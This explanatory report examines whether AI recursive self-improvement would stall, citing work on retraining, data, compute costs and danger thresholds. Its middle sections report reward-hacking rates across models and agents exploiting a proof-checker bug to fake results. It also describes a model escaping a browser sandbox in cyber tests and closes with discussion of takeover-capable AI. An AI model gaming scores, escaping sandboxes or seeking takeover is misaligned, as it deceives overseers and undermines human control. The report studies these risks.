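Developers could make their training runs shorter. If software becomes four times as efficient, a laboratory can use the whole gain to train a better model in the same 100 days, or it can cut the run to 50 days and get a smaller improvement. The shorter run also frees the chips sooner for experiments. A laboratory in a hurry would presumably choose shorter runs more often as its AI researchers got faster.

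Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much retraining would delay such an explosion. If the first training run lasts 100 days, the explosion takes about three times as long as it would without retraining, and more than ten months in total unless the other assumptions are very extreme. With a 30-day first run, it takes about twice as long, and more than seven months in total. A simpler analysis in the note predicts shorter delays because it assumes that training runs are already very short when the explosion begins. Both analyses treat retraining as delaying the explosion rather than preventing it, but neither shows that real training runs could keep getting shorter.

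Some improvements don't need a new training run. Developers can repeatedly improve an existing model through post-training (further training after pretraining) or rewrite the software around it. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far such methods can go. Ord expects software rewrites to stop helping quickly if nothing else changes. An agent that kept redesigning its own software might make some useful gains, but the underlying model would stay the same.

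These possibilities make generation time worth measuring. Ord suggests that governments could require leading laboratories to report it, especially for pretraining and for the reinforcement learning that follows. Growth rates alone can mislead. If AI capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, then under the standard model this would suggest an approaching asymptote. But if the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points, capability would never reach one.

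## Could good data or reliable tests of success run short?

A laboratory that shortened its training runs would still need good training data and a way to tell whether each new model was better than the last. More AI researchers can help with both. But extra thinking alone doesn't reveal what an experienced engineer knows but has never written down, or whether a research idea was worth pursuing.

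### Which data is scarce?

The older worry is that developers will run out of new text to train models on. *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, notes that models are growing faster than the supply of new text worth training on, and cites an estimate that developers could run out within this decade. It suggests that a shortage might slow progress but not stop it, because developers have other sources of data.

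*A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, a 2026 article on the AI news site Transformer, is about data that nobody has collected. In it, the former GovAI researcher Tom Reed points out that AI research consists of many skills that people learn on the job, such as designing experiments and running enormous computing clusters. Experts keep much of this knowledge in their heads, and some of it depends on studies that nobody has done yet. Even a model that learned more from each example would still need examples of these skills.

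Reed imagines every employee at the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera, narrating the job and answering the AI's questions. He suspects that developers would need months of recordings before they could start, that their first attempt to use them would fail, and that such delays would add up to several years. The example matters less for a software intelligence explosion, which needs no new chips, but AI could face the same kind of delays in learning the skills used inside an AI laboratory.

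Realistic practice tasks are also scarce. Developers train models in simulated environments with built-in scores. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds these environments for several leading AI developers, says the work depends heavily on human experts. For example, teaching a model to resist malicious instructions takes people who are very good at attacking models, and few are available to hire. He warns that a developer who goes too fast will "just produce slop".

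Results from the physical world take longest to collect. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars have taken decades because safety limits how fast each round of learning can go. An AI could propose a thousand chemical reactions in a minute, but it would still have to wait for each one to happen. A shortage of these results could leave AI superb at software but mediocre at laboratory science, without stalling the software loop.

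### Can models make their own data?

In mathematics and programming, models already generate some of their own training data. A model attempts many problems, a checker discards the wrong answers, and developers train the next model on the rest. That model solves some problems the old one couldn't, and the cycle repeats. In some systems that Chen and colleagues describe, models also supply the problems, with one copy setting problems at the edge of what another can solve.

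Davidson expects AI to get past the data shortage quickly. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, with many orders of magnitude less practice than Waymo's cars needed, so much better learning methods must be possible. AI researchers could look for these methods using mostly synthetic data, then use a little real data to check that they work in other fields. The teenager has also spent years watching how people and objects move, but a large AI model starts with a lot of general knowledge too, so the comparison still gives some reason for optimism.

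According to the Transformer article, AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on outside data and, by some guesses, use about 20% of their computing power to generate more. Davidson told the site that "the market economy will find a way." He is probably right about data that companies can buy, but money can't quickly produce more top experts.

Both sides mostly expect AI to overcome the shortage eventually. Optimists think that could take months, while sceptics think it might take five years, or 20. A five-year wait would still be a stall, even if rapid progress later resumed.

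AI research is probably less exposed to this shortage than most fields. Its experts already work for the companies that need the data, and its experiments run on computers that can record every step for use in training. But these records are much more useful if there is a reliable way to tell the good decisions from the bad ones.

### Why self-training needs an outside check

Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and one in ten wrong answers, and the next model is trained on the answers it accepts. If the current model gets 30% of its problems right, 81% of the accepted answers will be right, so the next model learns from much better work than the current one usually produces. On harder problems, where the current model gets only 2% right, just 17% of the accepted answers will be right, and the next model would learn mostly from mistakes. A checker can therefore work well on today's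 problems and fail on the harder ones that would help the model improve.

Chen and colleagues rank, from strongest to weakest, the signals of success that self-improving systems use. Proof checkers come first, because they don't accept false proofs if they work as designed. Next come tests that run a program, which a faulty program can still pass, and then AI judges, which are only as good as their own understanding. A model's confidence in its own answer comes last. Systems with stronger signals have improved themselves more, although Chen and colleagues call this a qualitative pattern and not a measured law. Researchers may also do more work where checking is easy, which would make the pattern look stronger than it is.

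One study in their survey, Mirror Loop, had models from three companies criticise and revise their own work for ten rounds with no outside information. The amount of real change per round fell by 55%, as the models increasingly reworded what they had already written. A single outside check in the third round led them to make real changes again.

Without such checks, errors can build up. A model that grades its own answers tends to reward the mistakes it is most confident about, and training on those mistakes makes it even more confident in them. Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* that models trained repeatedly on their own output lose the rarer parts of what they had learned and eventually degenerate.

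Developers don't have to train models this way, because they can keep adding real data and outside checks. According to Chen and colleagues, nobody knows how much is enough. If a small, fixed amount is enough, the supply of outside data hardly limits self-training. But if outside data has to remain a constant share of the total, self-training can grow only as fast as that supply.

Reliable tests don't guarantee stable training. In Lin's study of models learning to code, success rates rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes almost to zero, even though the tests were sound. A developer who noticed in time could go back to an earlier version, so this looks more like an engineering problem than a lasting limit.

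### When the score rises and the model doesn't improve

An agent might try a thousand changes to a training method and keep the one with the highest score. Each score reflects the change's real value plus some error. If value and error vary equally and both follow a bell curve, about half of the winner's lead will be error on average. Retesting removes the part due to chance, which is how METR caught the false gains in its NanoGPT runs.

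Retesting can't fix a flaw in the score itself. A test that gives extra marks for long answers will do so every time. Real improvements get harder to find as the search continues, but the flaw stays just as easy to exploit, so more and more of the measured gains come from exploiting it. Gao and colleagues found this pattern with models that learn to predict human ratings. As another model was trained further to raise its predicted ratings, its true quality rose and then fell.

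In a self-improving laboratory, scores could keep rising after the models stopped getting better at research. Chen and colleagues describe a small-scale case in which a system called A-Evolve-Training spent several weeks improving a 30-billion-parameter model with no human involvement. Partway through, its internal score reached record highs while its results on an outside test stayed flat. The system detected the mismatch and began treating a high internal score as a warning sign. It finished eighth among roughly 4,000 entries on a public leaderboard, but its recovery depended on having an outside result to compare with.

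*From AGI to ASI* calls the general difficulty the "Evaluation Problem" and considers it one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement. Self-improvement might stall because developers can't expand their tests and feedback fast enough without losing quality. Models already reach top scores on new benchmarks faster and faster. Once models surpass people, developers will also lose the human answers they now use for comparison.

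Even a proof checker can be unreliable if its code has bugs. In a 2026 case study by Paglieri and colleagues, agents worked on mathematical problems for a simulated conference. One found a bug that let it turn hard problems into trivial ones, and others quickly adopted the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating. Agents could perhaps help to prevent such cheating if a laboratory gave them that power.

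### How often do current models cheat?

Reward hacking means raising a score without achieving the goal behind it. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI safety company Gray Swan, measures how often agents do this on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages each one's results over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the rest of the range, with 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

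Some of the most capable models are near the top of this list, so more capable models don't necessarily cheat more. But even a low rate of cheating can cause trouble in research, because real successes are rare. If one run in twenty finds a genuine improvement, a model that fakes success in 4.1% of runs produces almost as many false discoveries as real ones. At 0.8%, about one apparent discovery in seven would be false. A laboratory would catch some of these false discoveries, and rates on research tasks may differ from Gray Swan's. But no test can count cheating that its designers don't recognise.

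### Does the loop lose something at every step?

Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, includes imperfect scores in a broader argument in *Lossy self-improvement*. He says a runaway loop requires AI that can keep producing better AI, a bigger improvement with each generation, and no friction slowing the process. Lambert expects AI to become central to its own development, but he thinks friction will undermine all of these conditions. He predicts that progress will look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight.

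Much of the friction comes from complexity, because a leading model has to do many things well. An agent can lower a model's test loss (its error in predicting text it hasn't seen) without making the model more useful to people. Lambert thinks the best researchers stand out by making many ideas work together. He estimates that more than 90% of the challenge in post-training is getting the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially without damaging the model's other abilities.

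Suppose a change that improves one ability has a 5% chance of harming each of the others. In a model with 20 important abilities, 38% of such changes would harm nothing else, compared with only 0.6% in a model with 100. The problem is less severe in real development, because researchers can accept small losses or repair them. But progress could still slow in this way even if agents got better at every separate task.

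Lambert calls this a "complexity brake", a term he takes from the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. As with duplicated work, historical estimates of r already include the effects of complexity on human researchers. Complexity therefore adds to the case for a stall only if it is growing faster than before or if AI copes with it worse than humans do. According to Lambert, agents are good at improving one metric but much less good at balancing many, which is some reason to think AI does cope worse.

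His experience with earlier automation makes him cautious too. During his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, people were very excited about software that searched automatically for better model designs, but it never changed his job. He expects language models to do more, but not to replace top researchers soon.

### How much can a loop achieve with goals it can measure?

The strongest reply is that a lot of AI research has goals that are easy to measure, such as training a model faster or running it on fewer chips. Lambert accepts that AI will automate much of this work, including some choices about model design. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how far a loop could get with measurable goals and well-protected scores.

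Their system, AIDE², spent eight days rewriting the software around an AI research agent. It proposed 99 rewrites and kept the seven that made the agent's work score higher on data the agent never saw. On four outside benchmarks, the final agent matched or beat one that the company's staff had developed over two years. On a separate set of tasks, the cheating rate fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for the human-designed agent, although the system hadn't selected rewrites for honesty.

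The gains were real, but they don't show that the loop was accelerating. The underlying AI models never changed. When an improved agent took over proposing rewrites, Srikanth and colleagues couldn't tell whether it did this better than the human-designed agent. A version from about halfway through the run also beat the final one on two of the four outside benchmarks, even though its hidden score was lower. That could be chance, or an early sign that the score was becoming a worse measure of what it was meant to track.

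Graders may also improve along with the models they grade. Chen and colleagues found at least five research efforts in 2026 that improved models and graders together, for example by training the grader. They consider it an open question whether this solves the problem or only moves it to the grader. For now, AI judges of research are too generous. On SoundnessBench, a set of 1,099 research proposals from conference submissions, twelve leading models consistently overrated how sound the proposals were.

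In Tadepalli's terms, measurable goals help more with efficiency than with capability. A laboratory can easily check whether a new model does familiar work more cheaply by comparing its results with the old model's. It is much harder to test whether a model has learned to choose research directions, which is one of the main tasks that still need people. AI research could therefore keep getting cheaper for years after the share of work that needs people stops shrinking.

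## Could money, chips or electricity run short first?

A laboratory could afford each AI researcher and still not have enough chips to run them all. AI researchers, their experiments, training runs and paying customers all share the same stock of chips. That stock grows only as fast as investors provide money, factories make chips and power stations supply electricity. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that it has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, doubling roughly every seven months. If that growth slowed, AI progress would probably slow too, unless better software could sustain it alone.

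### Sell computing power or use it for research?

A company that uses half its chips to serve customers and half for research could double its research compute by moving every chip to research, but only once, and it would lose all its revenue. If it kept the same split and its stock of chips grew 3.3-fold a year, its research compute would double in seven months with no chips taken from customers. Serving customers can therefore help research in the long run, because the revenue pays for more chips.

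A company can sell an hour of chip time today at a known price or use it for research, which might lead to a model that earns much more later or to nothing. As AI systems get better at research, companies have more reason to keep their chips for it. A company that expected an intelligence explosion within months might accept enormous losses to get there first, but only if it had savings or could persuade investors to cover them.

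### Can the companies afford to keep growing?

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). But quarterly growth slowed from about 144% to 47%, and the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. It mainly blames computing power bought on short-term contracts, which it says "currently costs significantly more" than power from its long-term deals. It also recorded $2 billion of charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. It would have made a profit without those charges, so the loss doesn't show that selling AI is unprofitable.

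Anthropic has also committed itself to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing power and infrastructure. Earning that much revenue would take 13 years at its third-quarter pace, or two years if revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter. Anthropic doesn't need to grow that fast, because it won't have to pay everything at once, but it does need to keep growing. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Its share sale in November raised another $81 billion, as Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*.

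OpenAI is in a weaker position. Its annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November. That was roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's expectations, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI reportedly expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year and is struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. A source told Forlini that OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for almost three years at that rate.

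Better AI may not automatically pay for more chips. OpenAI released a new model, but some early testers disliked it, and rivals were attracting customers. Anthropic says that lower prices and discounts took about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters. When several companies offer similar models, customers may get much of the benefit, leaving developers with less to spend on research.

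Large technology companies pay for many of the data centres. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, by Bloomberg's count (Stanciuc, 2026, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*). The Chinese technology site IT Home divides this into $1.3 trillion of leases and $1.9 trillion of other purchases. Some of the leases last 30 years, and some of the money is for things other than data centres, such as consumer devices. Alphabet's commitments are almost eight times as large as a year ago. But Alphabet and Meta, two of the world's most profitable companies, now have negative free cash flow, meaning their operations bring in less cash than they invest.

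The companies are therefore borrowing more. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns that AI financing is "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank expects large technology firms to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, over twice as much as last year, and the industry to need even more money in 2027. The Bank also thinks this demand for capital may be pushing up interest rates worldwide, which would make further data centres more expensive to finance.

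### What would happen to research if funding tightened?

A company short of cash would keep running its existing chips but might use more of them to serve customers. If it had split its chips equally between research and customers, moving a fifth of the total from research to customers would cut its research compute by 40%. Research could therefore slow even while the world's stock of chips was still growing.

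Companies would also buy fewer new chips, though they would still have to pay for their existing leases. The weakest developers might shut down or sell their computing power, which stronger ones could then rent for less. Anthropic, which has been paying high prices for short-term contracts, might even benefit. Trouble at one company, such as OpenAI, wouldn't necessarily slow the leading one. A general loss of confidence in AI would be more serious, because every developer would find it harder to raise money at once.

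The effect of a funding crisis also depends on when it happens. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the software feedback loop can't yet sustain an acceleration without more people or chips. If they're right, a funding crisis now would slow progress. If the loop became strong enough before the money ran short, it could continue on the chips that companies already owned.

### How far would a slowdown in computing power delay AI?

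Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, a paper written partly at METR, estimated the delay using METR's time horizon. In their model, computing power helps in two ways. More training compute makes a model more capable directly, and more experiment compute lets researchers find better algorithms. They write this as:

growth of time horizon = k · (1 + λ/β) · growth of computing power

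Here k is the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, as in the standard model, but here experiment compute is the only research input. If the ratio is 1, half of the progress comes from larger training runs and half from better algorithms. Both depend on compute, so if the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the time horizon halves too.

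For example, AI would need six doublings to go from tasks that take a person two and a half hours to tasks that take 160 hours, about a working month. At the 2019 to 2025 average of seven months per doubling, that would take three and a half years. If computing power grew half as fast throughout, it would take seven years. If the slowdown came only after three doublings, AI would reach 20-hour tasks on schedule and 160-hour tasks 21 months late. The longest tasks are delayed most because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown.

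Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections from 2025, in which growth in the company's computing power slowed from about 2028. AI would then reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% success rate seven years later than the earlier trend implied.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the model by comparing different sizes of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of language models whose members share nearly the same algorithms. Across about four orders of magnitude of training compute, the time horizon rose roughly as the model predicted, although the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. Two families are a small sample, and the researchers don't consider the result decisive.

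Their forecast isn't evidence about whether a software intelligence explosion will happen, because the model assumes that it won't. The model leaves out research labour, so adding a million AI researchers wouldn't change the forecast. A version in the appendix includes human labour and produces the same result if hiring slows along with growth in computing power. If AI labour kept growing quickly instead, that version would predict a shorter delay.

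Progress has also sped up since the period they studied. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, compared with the seven months in their forecast. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that developers gained roughly two years' worth of ordinary progress in 2024 and 2025 without increasing their computing costs any faster than before. It credits new methods such as larger-scale reinforcement learning. If that is right, AI progress depends less on growth in computing power than the model assumes. But these methods may provide only a one-time boost, and the post's author expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027.

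### Will there be enough chips and electricity?

The high price of Anthropic's short-term contracts suggests that computing power is scarce now. The supply more than triples every year, but demand is growing quickly too.

The current growth rate will be hard to maintain. If chips provide 40% more computing power per dollar and per unit of electricity each year, developers would still have to multiply both their spending and their electricity use by about 2.4 each year to increase computing power 3.3-fold. After four years, both would be about 31 times as high. A company that spent $100 billion on chips in the first year would then be spending $3.1 trillion a year, almost as much as the five technology companies have so far promised to spend in total over many years.

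Larger projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, published in 2025, estimated that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year between deciding to build and having working chips. OpenAI then had perhaps $15 billion worth of computing power, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this until about 2035.

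That was a best guess, and the companies' commitments are now far larger. Signing contracts early can prevent long lead times from causing delays, which is one reason to commit so much money in advance. But it doesn't guarantee that the buildings, chips and power will arrive on schedule. The Bank of England notes that uncertainty about how quickly companies can develop data centres has already made share prices more volatile. Energy prices have also risen since July because of the conflict in the Middle East.

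Epoch AI points out that if the supply of chips slowed, a laboratory could keep increasing the size of its largest training runs about fivefold a year by giving them a bigger share of its chips. That would leave fewer chips for experiments, AI researchers and customers, and it would stop working once training used most of them.

### Could hardware and the wider economy restart the loop?

A loop that stalls because the stock of chips is fixed may start again when the stock grows. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) combine the software loop with two others. AI can help design better chips, and it can increase economic output, which pays for more chips and research. They use "explosive growth" to mean growth whose rate keeps rising.

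Their general condition uses a matrix, a table of numbers with a row and a column for each stock that can build up, such as software, chips and data. Each entry gives the percentage by which additions to one stock speed up when another stock rises by 1%. The table's largest eigenvalue measures the combined strength of all the loops, and growth is explosive if it is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues work out a simpler version for AI software:

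software loop + revenue spent on training compute and data + revenue spent on research compute > 1

Each term is the strength of one feedback loop. The estimate described earlier implies a strength of just under 0.6 for the software loop. That loop would stall on its own, but growth could still accelerate if the two economic loops together added a little over 0.4. Nobody knows whether they do, and finding out would require five more numbers, including how much revenue rises as models improve. OpenAI's recent results suggest that the link between revenue and model improvement can be weak, at least for one company over a few months.

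*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by the same four economists (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues), gives a rough calculation for the whole economy. The calculation needs only the share of income that goes to workers, how quickly research gets harder in each field, and the share of tasks that AI can do. Automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth. Automating a task in computer hardware research would contribute about ten times as much as automating one in the production of ordinary goods and services, because hardware research has historically had unusually high returns.

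The 13% figure is low partly because the calculation sets the elasticity of substitution at 1, so the tasks that only people can do never put a ceiling on output. With a lower elasticity, growth would fade unless AI kept learning new tasks quickly enough. Even above the threshold, explosive growth might take many decades. But in one of the simulations, which also ignores bottlenecks, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and output grows without limit within six years.

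Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates about a 50% chance that the software loop could sustain an acceleration alone, compared with about 65% for better chip technology and about 80% for producing more chips. The loops most likely to keep going are also the slowest, because they depend on new factories and equipment. If the software loop stalled, the others might restart it only after several years.

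Some economists think those slower loops matter more. In a 2025 article for Epoch AI, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that most of AI's economic value will come from automating work across the economy, not from automating research. In their review of economic models, Trammell and Korinek similarly find that growth would rise dramatically if machines could do all the work of production, including making more machines. Automating research would speed up this change but might not be enough to cause it. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, quote the opposite view, that automated AI engineers would quickly solve every remaining problem in automating everything else.

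These claims are mainly about economic growth, and AI could become far more capable before the economy changed much. But if the software loop stalls, Erdil and Barnett's argument becomes much more relevant to AI progress. Developers would need money for more chips, and they would have to earn it from customers who want help with ordinary work or raise it from investors who expect them to earn money from those customers.

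## Would a stall come before AI becomes dangerous?

If the feedback loop stalled, AI could keep improving, and it might already be dangerous. How much a stall would help depends on how capable AI was by then and how quickly it improved afterwards.

In one hypothetical future, AI software steadily doubles in efficiency every eight months. In another, the feedback from recursive self-improvement speeds up progress for a while and then fades.

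| Doubling | Length of doubling (fading) | Month reached (fading) | Month reached (steady) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6 months | 6 | 8 |
| 2nd | 4 months | 10 | 16 |
| 3rd | 3 months | 13 | 24 |
| 4th | 4 months | 17 | 32 |
| 5th | 7 months | 24 | 40 |
| 6th | 14 months | 38 | 48 |
| 7th | 28 months | 66 | 56 |

Suppose AI becomes dangerous at the fourth doubling. In the fading case, the stall comes in month 13, when progress stops accelerating, and AI becomes dangerous only four months later, in month 17. With steady progress, AI reaches the same level in month 32. If the second doubling gave the first clear warning, people would have seven months to prepare in the fading case and 16 months with steady progress.

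If the dangerous level were the seventh doubling instead, steady progress would reach it ten months sooner than the fading acceleration would. A stall avoids the danger altogether only if progress stops below that level, and progress can continue long after it stops accelerating.

### Which thresholds has AI already reached?

Several leading developers have published safety policies that describe dangerous levels of capability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what these policies share, including commitments to halt development if worrying abilities appear before protections are ready.

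OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with "severe harm", meaning the death or serious injury of thousands of people or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It sets two thresholds for each dangerous ability, High and Critical. A model that reaches High generally needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI's policy is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards good enough for a Critical model.

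| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant in 2024 | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |

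The second test for Critical self-improvement requires a sustained fivefold acceleration of research. If people still did a fifth of the work at their usual pace, Amdahl's law would limit research to five times its original speed, so the loop could only just reach this threshold. A fivefold acceleration that faded within weeks wouldn't meet the test, even if it produced models with other dangerous abilities.

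OpenAI doesn't seem to have reached the Critical level for self-improvement. Its current "research intern" sounds closer to the High level. The company aims to create an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Cyber capability has advanced further. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in February 2026. By 7 August, it had preliminary evidence that Astra, a model still in development, might be Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that it was. In one test, Astra broke out of a well-protected web browser and ran commands on the host computer. In another, it combined several operating system flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

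OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026). So at least one dangerous ability has arrived before any stall, and without an intelligence explosion if Cunningham and colleagues are right that the feedback loop is still too weak to sustain itself.

A model can pass a danger threshold without causing severe harm. OpenAI gave only selected testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities at first, and added monitoring that can stop suspicious activity. In tests where people tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards would have to stop the rest, about one request in twelve.

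The policy under which OpenAI is supposed to halt development is also voluntary. The EU's AI Act requires leading developers to have such a policy, but OpenAI wrote its own thresholds and decides when a model has reached them. Fortune (2026) reported in July that some safety experts thought OpenAI might already have crossed its own red lines.

The main protection against losing control of AI so far may be that models aren't capable enough. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. METR reviewed that claim in October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training. METR called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the company's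 methods would detect a higher risk.

If METR is right, a stall in mid-2026 would have kept this risk low for a while. But each further improvement in the models weakens that protection, and better safeguards would have to make up for the loss.

### How far could AI get before the acceleration faded?

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) model what might happen after AI takes over all AI research while the stock of chips stays fixed. They assume that 30 AI systems replace each human researcher. Each system is as capable as that researcher but thinks 30 times as fast, so the laboratory has 900 times as much research labour. In their model, software progress immediately jumps to a faster pace. It then speeds up or slows down depending on r, the returns to research, and stops at the limit of what software can do on those chips.

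Davidson and Houlden estimate that the initial jump would make software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. They draw partly on a survey of five AI researchers, whose answers imply a tenfold jump when they estimate the total directly and a 28-fold jump when they estimate each source of the gain separately. A simple economic model gives a factor of 15. In that model, 30 times as many researchers would speed up progress 2.8-fold, and thinking 30 times faster would speed it up another 5.5-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median partly because weaker AI systems would already have found many of the easy improvements.

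Davidson and Houlden estimate how far software is from its limit by comparing it with human learning. They assume that training an AI able to do all AI research takes about 10,000 times as much computation as a person's brain uses in a lifetime of learning. Software could therefore improve about 10,000-fold before it learned as efficiently as people do. It might then improve further, because the brain has physical constraints that software doesn't. People also learn from less material than they could use, and much of what they do learn from is irrelevant or badly organised. Altogether, they allow for 6 to 16 tenfold improvements. AI progress from all sources has recently been worth about one tenfold improvement a year, so software would have 6 to 16 years' worth of progress left.

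They ran many simulations with different inputs and estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen within one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years' would. They also estimate about a 40% chance of at least three years' progress in four months. It took three years to get from GPT-2 to the first version of ChatGPT, but this progress would start from AI that could already match human experts at AI research.

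The acceleration could be brief even when the total progress is large. In the model, r falls steadily as software approaches its limit. With every input at its median, r starts at 1.2 and drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the limit. By a rough calculation from the model's equations, progress accelerates for only about four and a half months, reaching a pace about 30% faster than just after the initial jump. The first year still brings more than four years' worth of progress, mostly from the jump itself, so an early stall in the feedback would do little to reduce it.

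Davidson and Houlden don't put much faith in their exact numbers. Their estimate of r starts at 1.4, a figure from computer vision, which they raise to 4 and then lower to 1.2 through adjustments that are partly guesswork. The distance to the limit is even more uncertain. They acknowledge that the gains they allow for are much larger than any on record. The largest gain they cite is a roughly hundredfold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training a model like GPT-2, while their lowest estimate of the remaining room for improvement is a millionfold.

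The 60% also applies only once AI does all the research and nobody slows it down to check the results. The chance of reaching that point and then getting such an explosion must be lower. But the model leaves out new chips, which would add to the progress from software.

Davidson and Houlden cite two sceptics, Erdil and Barnett, who doubt that a software explosion would improve algorithms more than tenfold. A tenfold improvement is only about a year of progress by Davidson and Houlden's measure, but it could still matter a great deal if AI were already close to a dangerous level when the explosion started.

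### Could AI become able to take over without a boom in chip production?

In a forum post, Greenblatt and Mallen, two AI safety researchers, ask whether a developer could build "takeover-capable" AI before using AI to raise chip production to more than ten times the existing trend. They call an AI takeover-capable if it would have more than a 25% chance of gaining control of most of the world's resources, alone or with human allies, in a world where nobody else had powerful AI.

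Expanding chip production that much would take time because companies would have to build new factories. It would also make AI's power obvious and give other organisations some influence over what happened next. The Dutch company ASML, for example, makes machines that chip factories depend on, so ASML and the Dutch government could demand a say. If AI became dangerous before that expansion, the world would have less warning and fewer people could intervene.

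If AI surpasses the best human experts before 2040, Greenblatt and Mallen think there is about a 75% chance that a developer could build takeover-capable AI without the boom in chip production, and about a 60% chance that one would. Greenblatt gives only about a 50% chance that a software intelligence explosion is feasible, based on a rough estimate of how much extra research labour speeds up algorithmic progress. But developers might not need an explosion. A one-time research speedup from AI, without compounding gains, could be enough. Developers could also buy more of the chips that existing factories can make, or discover a major new method.

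A sceptic in the same discussion replies that AI has progressed by scaling up hardware, spending and algorithms together, and sees no reason for algorithms to pull far ahead of the other two, or to do so just as AI approaches the ability to take over. This is a reasonable objection to a long explosion driven by software alone, but it is less convincing against the other routes, some of which also use more chips.

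Another problem with the definition is that current models might count as takeover-capable. If no one else could have powerful AI, today's leading developer or a large country might already have a good chance of taking over eventually. Greenblatt accepts that the definition is problematic and later prefers one in which the AI is so capable that human institutions could no longer prevent a takeover by acting over the next few months. This definition is more useful for judging whether a stall would come soon enough, because it describes the point after which extra time might no longer help.

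### What do forecasters expect?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecasts much earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026. The update's forecasters all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow progress substantially. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

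The forecast rests mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. This is relevant, but the laboratories' productivity figures are hard to interpret, and a speedup so far doesn't show how long it will last. The forecast is also more aggressive than OpenAI's target of March 2028 for an automated researcher, which would still work under human supervision.

Anthropic describes three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls while people find more uses for existing AI. The cause might be a lack of research judgement, a shortage of chips or electricity, or a sudden shock to their supply. In the second, AI does most of the development work, while people set the direction and judge the results. A company of 100 people might then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. In the third, AI builds its own successors, and the pace of progress depends on computing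 power and the discovery of more efficient methods.

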